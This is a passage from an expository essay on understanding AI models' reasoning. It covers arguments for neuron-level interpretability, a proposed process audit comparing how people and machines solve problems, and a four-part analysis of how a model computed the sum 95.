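Some researchers are more hopeful about full explanations. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field gave up too early on studying individual neurons. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so researchers built stand-ins like the one for Haiku. Cammarata attributes much of this apparent mixing to flaws in early network designs and weak tools, and says that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons are selective, that short descriptions capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they will be active. Cammarata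 calls the larger claim a working hypothesis. Even if it is true, knowing what each part does is only a step towards knowing how billions of them produce one answer.

### Process audits

Richardson and colleagues propose to measure processes without tracing mechanisms. They argue that intelligence consists in trying, failing and revising, rather than in the finished product. Their process audit would give people and machines the same task and score how they go about it, using people's spoken thoughts and the machine's record of its steps, so a solver with a worse answer could score higher.

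The audit looks for seven features: trying and revising, building on earlier attempts over time, tolerating uncertainty, responding to the material, deciding how to frame the problem, answering to other people's objections, and changing as a result of the work. Richardson and colleagues describe four tests for them:

- The solver gets a problem that lacks the information needed for a single answer. Does it notice, or answer confidently anyway?
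- New information arrives halfway through. Does the solver change its approach?
- Someone disputes its answer. Does the solver deal with the objection, or just give in or write more?
- The solver returns to a related problem later, without its notes from the first session. Has it learned anything?

Nobody has yet run the complete audit, though other researchers have built tests for parts of it. Some evidence suggests that measures of this general kind are useful. In 2026, Milena Rmus and colleagues gave thirty cognitive tasks to people and advanced AI agents. Measures of how participants approached the tasks could distinguish the two groups even when they performed equally well.

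The last of the four tests can show whether an agent does better through retrieval, by looking up its earlier solution, or because the earlier work changed the agent itself. A test of a single answer could not show this. If the agent still does better after the researchers delete the record of its solution, the earlier work must have changed the agent.

But the audit would not identify an algorithm, and its designers don't intend it to. They call two systems strongly equivalent if they share the seven features, however implemented, and they consider matching algorithms too strict a standard for comparing brains with computers. The audit could not score a Clock network or a Pizza network, since neither makes or revises attempts at a solution. It also depends partly on written records, which Richardson and colleagues describe as often unfaithful. Its safer measures track what a solver does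 after the conditions change, because these don't rely on the solver's description of what it is doing.

### Four separate entries for one answer

Calling an answer "intuitive" or "System 1" records several things at once and implies that they go together. The evidence about Haiku's 95 supports four separate entries:

| Property | What the evidence shows about the answer 95 | What remains unknown |
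|---|---|---|
| Access: what can the model report or reason about? | It could report the answer, and the fact that 6 + 9 makes 15. Its account of the other steps was wrong. | Whether a different question or further training would let it report both pathways |
| Algorithm: how does it get from input to output? | It combined a rough estimate of the sum with a last digit from a learned table. | What the parts of the mechanism that the tracing missed contribute |
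| Learning history: how did it come to work this way? | Training adjusted its weights until it could add, and it learned to explain sums from people's explanations. | Which texts produced the pathways, and in what order they developed |
| Flexibility: what else can the same process do? | The last-digit lookup also works in tables, astronomical records and dates of journals. | How it copes with much longer numbers or unfamiliar number systems |

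Each entry rests on different evidence. The entry for access is based on comparing the model's explanation with its traced mechanism, the entry for flexibility on the model's behaviour in new settings, and the entry for the algorithm on interventions. The entry for learning history is the weakest, because Lindsey and colleagues studied the finished model and used what is known about how such models are trained to infer how its two abilities had developed.

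The algorithm entry does not fit a single kind of process. The model retrieved the last digit from a table of one-digit sums, but that table does not contain 95, so the model had to combine the digit with an estimate. If a person did this, we might call the result a quick guess that happened to be exact.

The entries can also change separately. A pocket calculator that carries digits uses the algorithm that Haiku described, but it can't report the steps, and it didn't learn them, because engineers designed it. A child who carries the 1 may use the same algorithm and be able to explain it. Developers might train Haiku to describe its two pathways correctly, which would change the first entry. That training might leave the pathways as they are or teach the model a new way to add that is easier to describe. Researchers couldn't tell which had happened from the improved explanation, so they would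 have to trace the sum again.
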